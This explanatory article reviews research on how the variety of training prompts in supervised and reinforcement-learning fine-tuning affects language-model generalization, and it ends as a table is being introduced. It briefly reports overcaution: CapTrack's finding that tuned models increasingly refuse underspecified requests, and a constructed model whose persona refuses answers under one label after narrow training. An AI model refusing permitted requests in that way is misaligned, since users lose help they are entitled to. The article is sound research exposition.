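# Prompt diversity in reinforcement learning fine-tuning and its effect on generalization

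## What does it mean for training prompts to be homogeneous?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with questions about Germany and Italy. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which consists of several rounds of fine-tuning in which the model responds to prompts and an optimizer adjusts its weights to make good responses more likely.

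Prompt homogeneity is a lack of variety in the prompt distribution, which is the set of training prompts together with how often the trainer samples each one. A training prompt is the model's whole input, including any system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fixed wording around the question and descriptions of tools. Training prompts are always less varied than what users will later type. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on a few thousand school maths problems, all with the same instruction, and then release it to people who want help with a legal letter or who connect it to a web browser.

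### Where prompts enter post-training

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds of optimization. One is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce a ready-made response to each prompt. The loss usually covers only the response tokens, so the model learns what to write after that kind of prompt.

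Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses prompts in two stages. First, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then responds to a possibly different set of prompts, and the optimizer updates it to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known one. RLVR therefore needs prompts with checkable answers, which favours maths and code even before anyone decides how varied the prompts should be.

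The sets used at each stage of training differ greatly in size. By Lambert's account, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method ChatGPT later used, had about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the research institute Ai2, used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, but only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek-R1 relied far more on reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and its developers then instruction-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, a quarter of them general queries, to make it a general-purpose model again. Several developers in 2026 go further and train a separate specialist model for each domain, then distil the specialists into a single model. Each specialist has a narrow prompt distribution by design, and the variety returns only during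 distillation.

### What reinforcement learning optimizes

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, meaning the language model with weights $\theta$ seen as a distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Let $D$ be the prompt distribution and $r(x,y)$ the reward. Reinforcement learning then maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big].$$

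$J$ is the average score of the model's responses to prompts drawn from $D$. Many trainers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model (the KL divergence, a measure of distance between two distributions), but they compute that penalty on the sampled prompts too. So if a prompt never comes up in $D$, the model could get better or worse on it without changing $J$.

Behaviour on such prompts still changes, because the same weights produce every response. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) observed this within a training set in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on several thousand maths questions and looked at the questions that the policy had not yet solved. Every response to these questions had earned a reward of zero, so the reward supplied no gradient. The policy still produced fewer distinct answers to them than the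 base model did in the same number of samples, because training on the solved questions had also narrowed its answers to the unsolved ones.

How a single prompt pushes the weights depends on the algorithm. The most common choice in RLVR is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of $G$ responses, or rollouts, for the same prompt and compares each with the group. Rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

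$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$, and the eight advantages sum to zero. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers it for the tokens in the other six.

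If only one of the eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is about +2.65; if four are correct, each of them gets +1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all rollouts earn the same reward, a bias that Lambert discusses and some variants of GRPO remove. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Rewards are compared only between rollouts for the same prompt, so prompt diversity affects the objective only through the outer average over $D$.

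### Five ways for prompts to be alike

Consider an invented training set of five maths questions:

- Pens cost £2 for 3. What do 12 pens cost?
- Pencils cost £2 for 3. What do 12 pencils cost?
- A car burns 6 litres of fuel per 100 km. How much does it burn over 250 km?
- A recipe for 4 people needs 300 g of rice. How much do 10 people need?
- A printer prints 40 pages in 5 minutes. How many does it print in 12?

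Every question has the same instruction, to reason between a pair of tags and put the answer in a box. If the policy also answers each question correctly in about six of eight attempts, the set of prompts is homogeneous in five respects.

| Kind of homogeneity | Meaning | In the invented set | A change to this respect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same prompt or a near copy keeps coming up | The pencils question copies the pens question, and fifty passes over the set show each prompt fifty times | A fresh proportion question in place of the copy, and fewer passes |
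| Single template | One fixed wording and markup surrounds every question | Tags and a box, every time | "Answer in one line" around some of the questions |
| Few tasks or subjects | The questions call for the same kind of work | Every answer comes from one proportion | A logic puzzle or a short program to debug, about as hard |
| Narrow difficulty | The policy succeeds on all prompts at a similar rate | Six in eight throughout | Proportion problems with more steps |
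| Single setting | Every prompt calls for the same form of interaction | One message in, one message out, no tools | The same sums inside a spreadsheet task that takes several turns |

These respects vary independently, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of their diversity. A million different proportion questions would eliminate the repetition but remain just as homogeneous in the other four respects.

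Published experiments often change one row and hold the rest fixed. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, observe that almost all work on RLVR trains with a single reasoning format per run. They kept a fixed set of 8,500 maths problems and varied only the template, drawing one at random from a pool of 13 or 35 each time a question came up. In the notation above, the sampled prompt is $T_k(q)$, template $k$ applied to question $q$, and the average runs over both templates and questions. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, narrowed the subject matter instead, sorting some 17,000 maths prompts into 1,000 clusters by similarity and training on only the largest clusters.

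Difficulty differs from the other properties because it depends on both the prompt and the policy. A question that is hard for a small model may be trivial for a large one, and it gets easier for the same model as training goes on. A set of prompts that vary in difficulty at the start of training can therefore be homogeneous by the end. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through repeated passes over a standard set of competition maths problems, and a large share of the prompts soon gave nearly uniform results. It estimated how much the outcomes varied from the number of rollouts its method spent on each prompt.

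### Varied prompts and varied responses

Diversity among prompts is easy to confuse with diversity among the responses to one prompt. The standard gauge of the latter is policy entropy, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines as an average over all prompts $x$ in a dataset and all positions $t$ in the response:

$$H=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big].$$

Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and near zero when one token has almost all the probability. It usually falls sharply during RLVR, a drop called entropy collapse. Jin and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop. Tokens that already have high probability appear most often in the rollouts, and when such a rollout has a positive advantage, the update makes those tokens more likely and unsampled tokens less likely. In their experiments, training only on non-negative advantages left entropy at 0.015,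 compared with 0.88 when training only on non-positive ones. Variety in the wording of responses closely tracked entropy, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Collapse also weakens GRPO's training signal because, as *STARE* (2026) notes, the rollouts within a group become more alike, and identical rollouts provide no signal.

Lower entropy is not necessarily bad. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because the model makes fewer errors, writes less padding or loses a correct approach, and that the average alone does not show which has happened. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), GRPO raised a small model's first-try success from 15.2% to 28.4% while the average number of distinct solution approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.71. The chance of at least one success in 32 tries still rose from 60.3% to 65.1%, so for this model the gain in accuracy outweighed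 the loss of diversity.

Varied prompts also don't guarantee varied responses. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much responses to the same prompt differ in meaning at each stage of Olmo 3, a family of models with open training data. Instruction tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples removed 62% of the base model's diversity. The paper attributes this loss to the responses, all of which came from two teacher models. A sister model, tuned further on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, had 38% less diversity than the base model. The number of teachers is a likely cause of the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate it because the datasets differ in other ways too, including that the second strips out the reasoning.

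Prompt variety has some influence on response variety. When Jin and colleagues cut their 17,000 prompts to 616 from the nine largest clusters, final entropy dropped from 0.118 to 0.024. With a random sample of 616 it ended at 0.029, which suggests that most of the drop came from having fewer prompts and little from their narrower subject matter. Average accuracy on maths benchmarks was slightly higher with the 616 clustered prompts (45.1%) than with the full set (44.1%), but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries was lower (69.6% against 74.4%).

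### Four tests of generalization

Generalization can mean at least four things for a model trained on the pens and pencils prompts. The model might answer a new question of the same kind, such as one about the scale of a map, in the familiar template. It might answer the pens question in a new template. It might improve at a task that wasn't in the training, such as a geometry proof. Or it might keep abilities it already had, such as translating a letter or turning down a dangerous request. Testing this last kind, called capability retention, means checking for a loss rather than a gain, so it requires a measurement of the model from before fine-tuning.

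Results on the four differ in practice. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to act over several turns in simulated environments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on the easy tasks of a web shop improved from 17.4 to 77.5 points on the shop's hard tasks. Training on the whole shop added 57.9 points there and an average of 4.8 points in four other environments. Training the same starting model in a grid world lowered its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

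Fine-tuning also affects a model's existing abilities unevenly. *CapTrack* (2026) found that instruction tuning barely changed comprehension of given texts, yet cut compliance with underspecified requests by 17.5% in a Llama model and 54.9% in a Gemma model, which increasingly refused them. By contrast, Lambert cites Tülu 3 as a model that kept its broader skills after reinforcement learning on maths prompts alone.

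The training objective scores behaviour only on sampled prompts, and many policies that behave alike on those prompts behave differently on others, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model will pass the next. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", before each of a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then used instruction tuning to give a small model two personas in equal proportion: Alice, who answers correctly under label A and refuses under B, and Bob, who does the reverse. After reinforcement learning on prompts with label A only, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A but fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions under B. The model had not lost its knowledge of science; training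 had made it behave like Alice, who refuses under B.

The mathematics behind this is short. Treat the policy as a mixture of fixed components, $\pi_w=\sum_i w_i\pi_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are a softmax of adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ and component $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ on the training prompts. The objective is then $\sum_i w_i r_i$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j w_j r_j.$$

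Components with above-average reward gain weight, and in the long run only those with the highest training reward keep any. The formula does not include how components behave on any other prompt. If two components tie for the highest reward, the gradient is larger for the one that started with more weight, so training widens its lead.

Barzdukas and colleagues present their model, a mixture of two named characters, as an existence proof. Real models are not such mixtures, and the researchers don't expect natural failures to look much like theirs. The part of their result most likely to matter outside the laboratory is that different policies can tie, earning the same reward in training. More policies tie when the prompts are homogeneous, and which one the model learns then depends on habits it had before fine-tuning. The same narrow prompt set could therefore harm one model but not another.

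## What did instruction tuning show about varied tasks and wordings?

Much of the early evidence on prompt diversity comes from instruction tuning. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups collected existing datasets for language tasks, such as translation, summarization or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and wrote instruction templates for the examples. They fine-tuned a model on the mixture and tested it on kinds of task they had left out. This let them vary the number of tasks separately from the number of templates per task. Training on more tasks improved performance on unseen ones in all of these experiments, but the evidence on whether more templates helped was mixed.

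### More tasks or more templates

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model on 62 datasets and named the result FLAN. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and counted a task as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from its cluster. In one experiment, they held out three clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven.

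They had also written ten templates for each dataset to keep the model from overfitting to any one of them, but using one, four or ten templates made very little difference. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised performance by almost 10%, and with four datasets the small benefit of extra templates disappeared. But training on bare inputs and outputs, with no instructions, lowered the average on four held-out clusters from 55.2 to 37.3.

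Soon afterwards, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a different result on templates in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters, and its templates were written by 36 volunteers who were encouraged to be creative. With the number of training steps fixed, they compared one template per dataset with an average of 5.7. Using more templates raised median accuracy on 8 of 11 unseen datasets and narrowed the gap between good and bad test wordings on 7. The accuracy result is only suggestive, because if each dataset were equally likely to improve or worsen, eight or more would improve by chance about one time in nine. In another comparison, adding training datasets raised median accuracy on all five unseen datasets but didn't reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

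Sanh and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because their own templates varied more than FLAN's. In one of their templates, the user introduces themselves as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two questions. FLAN's instructions were typically a single sentence. Nobody tested this explanation directly, but training on ten close paraphrases plausibly helps little more than training on one.

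Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used a far larger set of tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. It had 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and a few examples. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on up to 757 of them and tested it on 119 English tasks of other types. They scored responses with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Each doubling of the number of training tasks raised the score by about the same amount, but adding more examples of the same tasks stopped helping at 64 per task. A smaller model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

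Adding tasks usually also adds examples, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. The plateau at 64 examples suggests that variety matters more, and *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) tested this by fixing the total number of examples. On synthetic symbolic tasks, models generalized better when trained on many distinct instructions with few examples each than on fewer instructions with more examples each. They also generalized better when the instructions differed in meaning. When the examples were spread unevenly across instructions, having more instructions offset some of the harm. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned pretrained language models. Synthetic tasks make this control possible, but they leave out much of what a real model gains from pretraining, including knowledge of the subject.

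*The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the early experiments, which used up to 1,836 tasks. For all but the smallest model, scores on MMLU, a held-out set of exam questions in 57 subjects, again rose with the logarithm of the number of tasks. Scores on tasks in the training set peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less for larger models. Longpre and colleagues also warn against treating all tasks as equal units, because a model can stop benefiting from more tasks if too many come from one source.

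Existing datasets can provide new tasks without further data collection. For example, swapping the inputs and outputs of a question-answering dataset creates a task where the model has to write the question. In one study, leaving these inverted tasks out of training lowered MMLU accuracy from 50.3% to 41.7%.

### Prompts in an unfamiliar form

A prompt can differ from the training prompts in form as well as wording. It might define a task, show worked examples of it, or do both. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on each of these forms and tested every model on all of them.

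| Each training prompt contained | Test: definition only | Test: two examples only | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples only | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model that had only seen examples did badly when given only a definition. The model trained on both could use either, though it did slightly worse than the models trained on just one. T0 also did badly on these test tasks. It scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of a comparable model without instruction tuning, while a model of the same size trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 62.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that their prompts looked too different from the ones T0 was trained on. If so, the many wordings in T0's training data didn't prepare it for prompts with long definitions and worked examples.

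Longpre and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of prompts with and without worked examples. The mixture mostly improved performance on both kinds of prompt, although they had expected a trade-off. When they removed the prompts with examples from training, MMLU accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.3% on prompts without examples and from 52.4% to 38.7% on prompts with them. One exception was BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the model did slightly better on prompts without examples if it had trained only on such prompts (27.6% against 26.2%).

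Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ALERT*, checked whether models fine-tuned to reason overfit to templates. They started from two sizes of OPT, an open language model, with 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version on answers alone and another on answers with explanations, using the same ten datasets. They then tested all the models on 20 datasets with five templates, which differed in how they combined instructions, worked examples and requests to explain.

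The answer-only models copied the format of the worked examples less often than the original models did, and their scores varied more between templates. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had biased them towards the training format. The experiment supports this only partly, because four of the five test templates contained explanations, which the answer-only models had never been trained on. The models trained on explanations followed the templates better, though their scores still varied more than the original models' did. ALERT doesn't test whether varying the templates during training would solve the problem, since no run did so.

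The answer-only models did worse than the original OPT on exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a response identical to the reference. If the reference is "Paris", for example, "paris." counts as wrong. When Yu and colleagues ignored differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, the answer-only models did better than the original. Fine-tuning had improved their answers but made the formatting less reliable, so someone who looked only at exact match would have concluded that it had damaged their reasoning.

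### When the instruction never changes

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and varied prompts by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two games.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid and can't pull them back, so a careless move may make the puzzle unsolvable. The training set had 3,981 positions from puzzles with one box on a 6×6 grid, each paired with a correct move: up, down, left or right. The researchers then changed the commands without changing the puzzles. In one test prompt, the model had to write 1 for up, 2 for down, 3 for left and 4 for right. Another used the letters A to D, and a third used a mixture of symbols, digits and letters.

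In the other game, General Points, the model gets four cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. In the 10,000 training examples, a jack, queen or king always counted as 10. In some test prompts, it counted as 5 or 7.

After training on a fixed prompt, Qwen solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles with the original commands and none with any of the new ones. Lin and colleagues tested whether it had memorized solutions without learning the game, using what they call a fake environment. The prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the game program accepted only the original words. A model that followed the prompt would fail every time, yet Qwen solved 93% of puzzles and Llama 90%. Both models could still play Sokoban, but they ignored the part of the prompt that defined the commands.

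The researchers proposed varying that part as a remedy. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words and stated in the prompt which direction each one meant. They also trained some models on demonstrations with written reasoning and others with reinforcement learning. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

| Training | Original words | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | 10×10 grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
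|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers, fixed prompt | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SFT on reasoning, fixed prompt | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed prompt | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |

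Varied prompts took the answer-only model from complete failure to between 84% and 92% on commands it had never seen, though its score on the original commands fell by seven points. Llama's results were similar. All the figures are somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests (leaving out the fake environment), but that can't account for a difference this large.

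In General Points, training used several values for the face cards, such as 8 for all of them, or 7, 8 and 9 for the jack, queen and king. With answers alone, this variety raised success when face cards counted as 5 from zero to 64% for Llama and from 23% to 71% for Qwen. Performance with the original values also improved. The fake-environment test gave less consistent results in this game. Llama trained on the fixed prompt scored 68%, as the explanation predicts, but Qwen scored only 1%, so Qwen's weakness in this game must have another cause.

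To see why random words would make a model use the instruction, let $s$ be a Sokoban position, $d(s)$ the right direction to move, and $m$ the mapping from directions to words that the prompt states. The model should write $m(d(s))$. If $m$ is always the same, the right word depends only on $s$, so a policy that looks up the word in the prompt has the same loss as one that has memorized the four words. The two policies tie, in the sense that Barzdukas and colleagues describe, and training doesn't favor the one that reads the prompt.

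Now suppose the words for each example come at random from a vocabulary of $V$ words. For a policy that ignores the mapping, every word is equally likely to be right, so its average loss on that word is at least $\log V$, or about 6.9 for 1,000 words. A policy that uses the mapping can get close to zero. The two policies no longer have the same loss, so gradient descent favours the one that uses the prompt.

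The models already had some of this ability when training began. Early in training on the fixed prompt, most of their responses still used the commands that the test prompt asked for, but they stopped doing this as training continued. Training on varied prompts helped the models keep this ability.

The benefit was limited to what the researchers had varied, which was the instructions. Varied prompts did not improve results on harder Sokoban puzzles, and Qwen's success rate on the larger grid with two boxes fell from 19% to 9%. In General Points, when the face cards counted as 12, a number outside the training range, varied prompts raised Qwen's success rate only from 7% to 9%. Demonstrations with written reasoning alone raised it to 85%, and combining them with varied prompts raised it to 90%. Developers who want a model to handle harder problems as well as new instructions would therefore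 need more than varied prompts.

### Does SFT memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

Lin and colleagues were responding to a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", which compared the two methods on tasks with text and images, including General Points. In Lin and colleagues' summary, SFT did well on familiar prompts but often failed when the instructions or the visual input changed. Reinforcement learning that started from an SFT checkpoint did better under both changes.

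The new experiment undermines the part of this evidence that comes from changing the instructions. SFT failed with one prompt and succeeded with many, so the failure wasn't inherent in the method. The usual comparison with reinforcement learning also changes two things at once, because models trained with reinforcement learning typically write out their reasoning and SFT models trained on bare answers don't. It is fairer to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on written-out reasoning, using a fixed prompt for both. In the table above, SFT on reasoning did better with numbers (0.80 against 0.69), reinforcement learning did better with mixed symbols (0.55 against 0.22), and they were close with letters. Llama's results add little, since reinforcement learning got it to only 43% on the original puzzles.

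This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. Lin and colleagues first trained a Qwen3-8B model with reinforcement learning on each game, then used its correct responses as the demonstrations with reasoning, so SFT was partly teaching what reinforcement learning had found. Reinforcement learning also did better in one hard case, where Llama solved 37% of five-card problems, compared with 23% for the best SFT model. The study covered two text-based games, so it didn't test Chu and colleagues' results on images or the separate evidence that SFT causes more forgetting.

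Lin and colleagues also did not run reinforcement learning with varied prompts. Varied prompts might have helped there too, since models can also overfit to a template under reinforcement learning. The slogan holds only in a narrower form: with a fixed prompt, SFT on bare answers generalizes much worse to new instructions than reinforcement learning does. This is a good reason to vary the prompts, but a weak reason to avoid SFT.

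### Varied demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Many developers train a model with SFT on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, studied how variety in the SFT data affects the result of the reinforcement learning. Most of their comparisons keep the same pool of prompts and change which solutions the model imitates, so they test varied responses. One experiment also varied the prompts, which allows a rough comparison between varying prompts and varying responses.

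The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles from either 16 or 399 environments, each of which generates one kind of puzzle. The solutions came from one, six or twelve teacher models. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on a different collection of puzzles and measured the share of held-out puzzles it solved at least once in 64 attempts. Varying the solutions raised this share considerably more than varying the puzzles did. Using twelve teachers instead of one raised it by about 18 points with either set of environments. Using 399 environments instead of 16 raised it by at most 6.4 points, and by less than half a point when there were twelve teachers.

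Twelve teachers might help only because some are better than the single teacher. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues also selected varied and similar sets of the same size from one model's solutions. They judged similarity by the sequence of reasoning steps, such as splitting a problem into cases or checking a result. After reinforcement learning, models trained on the varied sets scored 3.4 to 6.2 points higher on ten maths benchmarks, measured as the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

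Their explanation is that varied solutions give GRPO more prompts with mixed results, the only ones it learns from. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

With eight rollouts, the chance of at least one success is about 8% for a prompt the policy solves 1% of the time and 57% for one it solves 10% of the time. If SFT on varied solutions lets the policy occasionally solve more of the hard problems, more prompts will produce a useful signal, even if average accuracy doesn't improve.

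Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in a 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. After SFT on varied solutions, 35 of 64 maths prompts (54.7%) had mixed results, compared with 30 (46.9%) after SFT on similar solutions. Average accuracy was slightly lower with the varied solutions. The sample was small, but a second pair of models showed the same tendency on puzzles, which makes the explanation more credible. It is still less certain than the gains themselves.

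## How far can the same prompts be repeated in RL?

A developer who runs out of checkable problems for RLVR can either collect more or reuse the ones they have. The reuse factor is the number of times a training run uses each unique prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, a high reuse factor encourages memorization because the model sees the same response every time. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new responses each time a prompt is repeated, and several experiments since 2025 have tested how much repetition this allows.

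### One problem in place of a dataset

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the most extreme case by training on a single problem. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained on a large amount of mathematical text. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, so every training step produced 1,024 new attempts at it.

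To choose the problem, they trained the model on 1,209 maths problems for 500 steps and recorded its accuracy on each problem in every pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that accuracy varied. The top-ranked problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail, where pressure is proportional to the area times the cube of the speed. The untrained model usually got every step right before the last one, which is to take the cube root of 2048 (about 12.70). The dataset gives the answer as 12.8, which is slightly wrong. Of the untrained model's answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8.

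The best single result came from a geometry problem ranked thirteenth. Training on it raised accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as training on all 1,209 problems. The average over six maths benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the full set. Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which slightly inflates every run's scores.

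The run on the full set of 1,209 problems also repeated its data. With 128 prompts per step, it had used each problem about 165 times by its best checkpoint at step 1,560. The geometry problem had been used 256,000 times by step 2,000. The experiment therefore compares heavy repetition with extreme repetition. A run on 7,500 problems, which used each about 34 times, did only slightly better than both (36.7%).

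Accuracy on the single training problem approached 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. Visible overfitting to the sail problem began only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million rollouts, when the model's solutions to it started to mix correct working with unintelligible text in several languages. At step 1,860, the model still wrote normal solutions to the test problems and solved 74% of MATH500.

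### Why a repeated prompt can keep teaching

When a model imitates a fixed response $y^*$ to a prompt $x$, each update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x).$$

Every pass has the same target, so repetition pushes the probability of that exact wording towards one. The gradient in reinforcement learning is instead

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

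where $A$ is the advantage. Here the responses come from the current policy, so each pass tries out new solutions and makes them more or less likely according to their rewards. Nothing ties the model to one wording. GRPO's update also stops by itself once every rollout in a group is correct.

A problem the model always solves provides no signal, but training can still improve generalization after saturation because a model with near 100% accuracy makes occasional errors. If the model is right 99% of the time, roughly ten of the 128 groups in a step still contain an error and provide a signal. At 99.9%, about one group does. GRPO gives a lone wrong rollout a large negative advantage, so these rare errors have a large effect. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the gradient from the reward stayed above zero after step 100.

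The model keeps making errors partly because of an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that rewards higher policy entropy. Without it, the model improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling the rollouts at a higher temperature added 0.8. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing solutions, while the reward on the familiar problem penalizes those that lead to wrong answers. If so, the single problem would serve more to test these new approaches than to teach mathematics. They leave a rigorous analysis to later work.

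The experiments did rule out "grokking" as an explanation. In grokking, a small network first memorizes its training data and generalizes only much later, and this depends heavily on weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). But training on the reward alone reached 71.8% on MATH500, while training with weight decay and the KL penalty but no reward reached only 39.0%.

### How much of the gain is formatting

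Only 60% of the untrained model's MATH500 responses put a final answer in the required box, where the grader could read it, and up to about 40% ended in repeated text. The model could therefore score much higher just by learning to end its responses with a boxed answer.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues rewarded any response with a readable final answer, right or wrong. Training on the sail problem with this format reward alone raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when the reward required a correct answer. About 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the gain on the six-benchmark average thus required no information about which answers were right.

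The full set gave almost the same result, 65.0% with the format reward and 73.6% with the normal one. Most of the improvement was available from any prompt, so the single problem had to match the full set of 1,209 only on the remainder. The single problem added 5.8 points to the average beyond what the format reward gave, and the full set added 7.2.

Wang and colleagues also trained on the entropy bonus alone, with no reward. After 20 steps, MATH500 accuracy had risen 27.4 points to 63.4%. Further training made the output random and reduced accuracy to zero. They suspect the early gain also came from formatting, since it is about as large as the gain from the format reward. The same training added only 7.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that rarely got stuck repeating text.

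Some problems worked much better than others. Wang and colleagues tried training on each of 14 problems separately. Twelve of them brought MATH500 accuracy to between 64.0% and 74.4%, and the weakest of these did no better than the format reward. Training on the other two brought it to 54.0% and 45.0%. The model almost never earned a reward on either, because one had a wrong answer in the dataset and the other was too hard.

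A wrong answer does the most harm when the model can learn to give it. When the researchers changed the answer to the sail problem from 12.8 to 12.7, accuracy on MATH500 changed little (73.4%). When they changed it to 4, the model learned to answer 4, and accuracy was only 57.0%. When they changed it to a large number that the model never guessed, accuracy was 64.4%, close to the result without any reward.

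Wang and colleagues accept that format correction explains much of the gain but argue that it can't explain all of it. On MATH500 and two other benchmarks, accuracy kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off. A second language model, which judged the answers whether or not they were boxed, agreed closely with the automatic grader, so the gain didn't come only from boxing answers the model already had. The content of the training problem mattered too. Training on the full sail problem raised the six-benchmark average to 35.0%, while training on a version cut down to "calculate the cube root of 2048" raised it to 30.0%, barely better than with the format reward.

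These replies show that something beyond format improved, but not that the model learned new mathematics. Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that it mostly didn't. When they put the sail problem and a solution in the prompt of the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without any training, its MATH500 accuracy rose from 51.0% to 75.4%, most of the way to the 79.2% it reached after training on that problem. One worked example can hardly supply the knowledge for 500 varied problems, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

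### Results on other models

If training on one problem mainly brings out existing ability, the result should depend on what the model learned in pretraining. The table shows five models' average scores across the six maths benchmarks, in per cent. The single problem is always the one about the sail.

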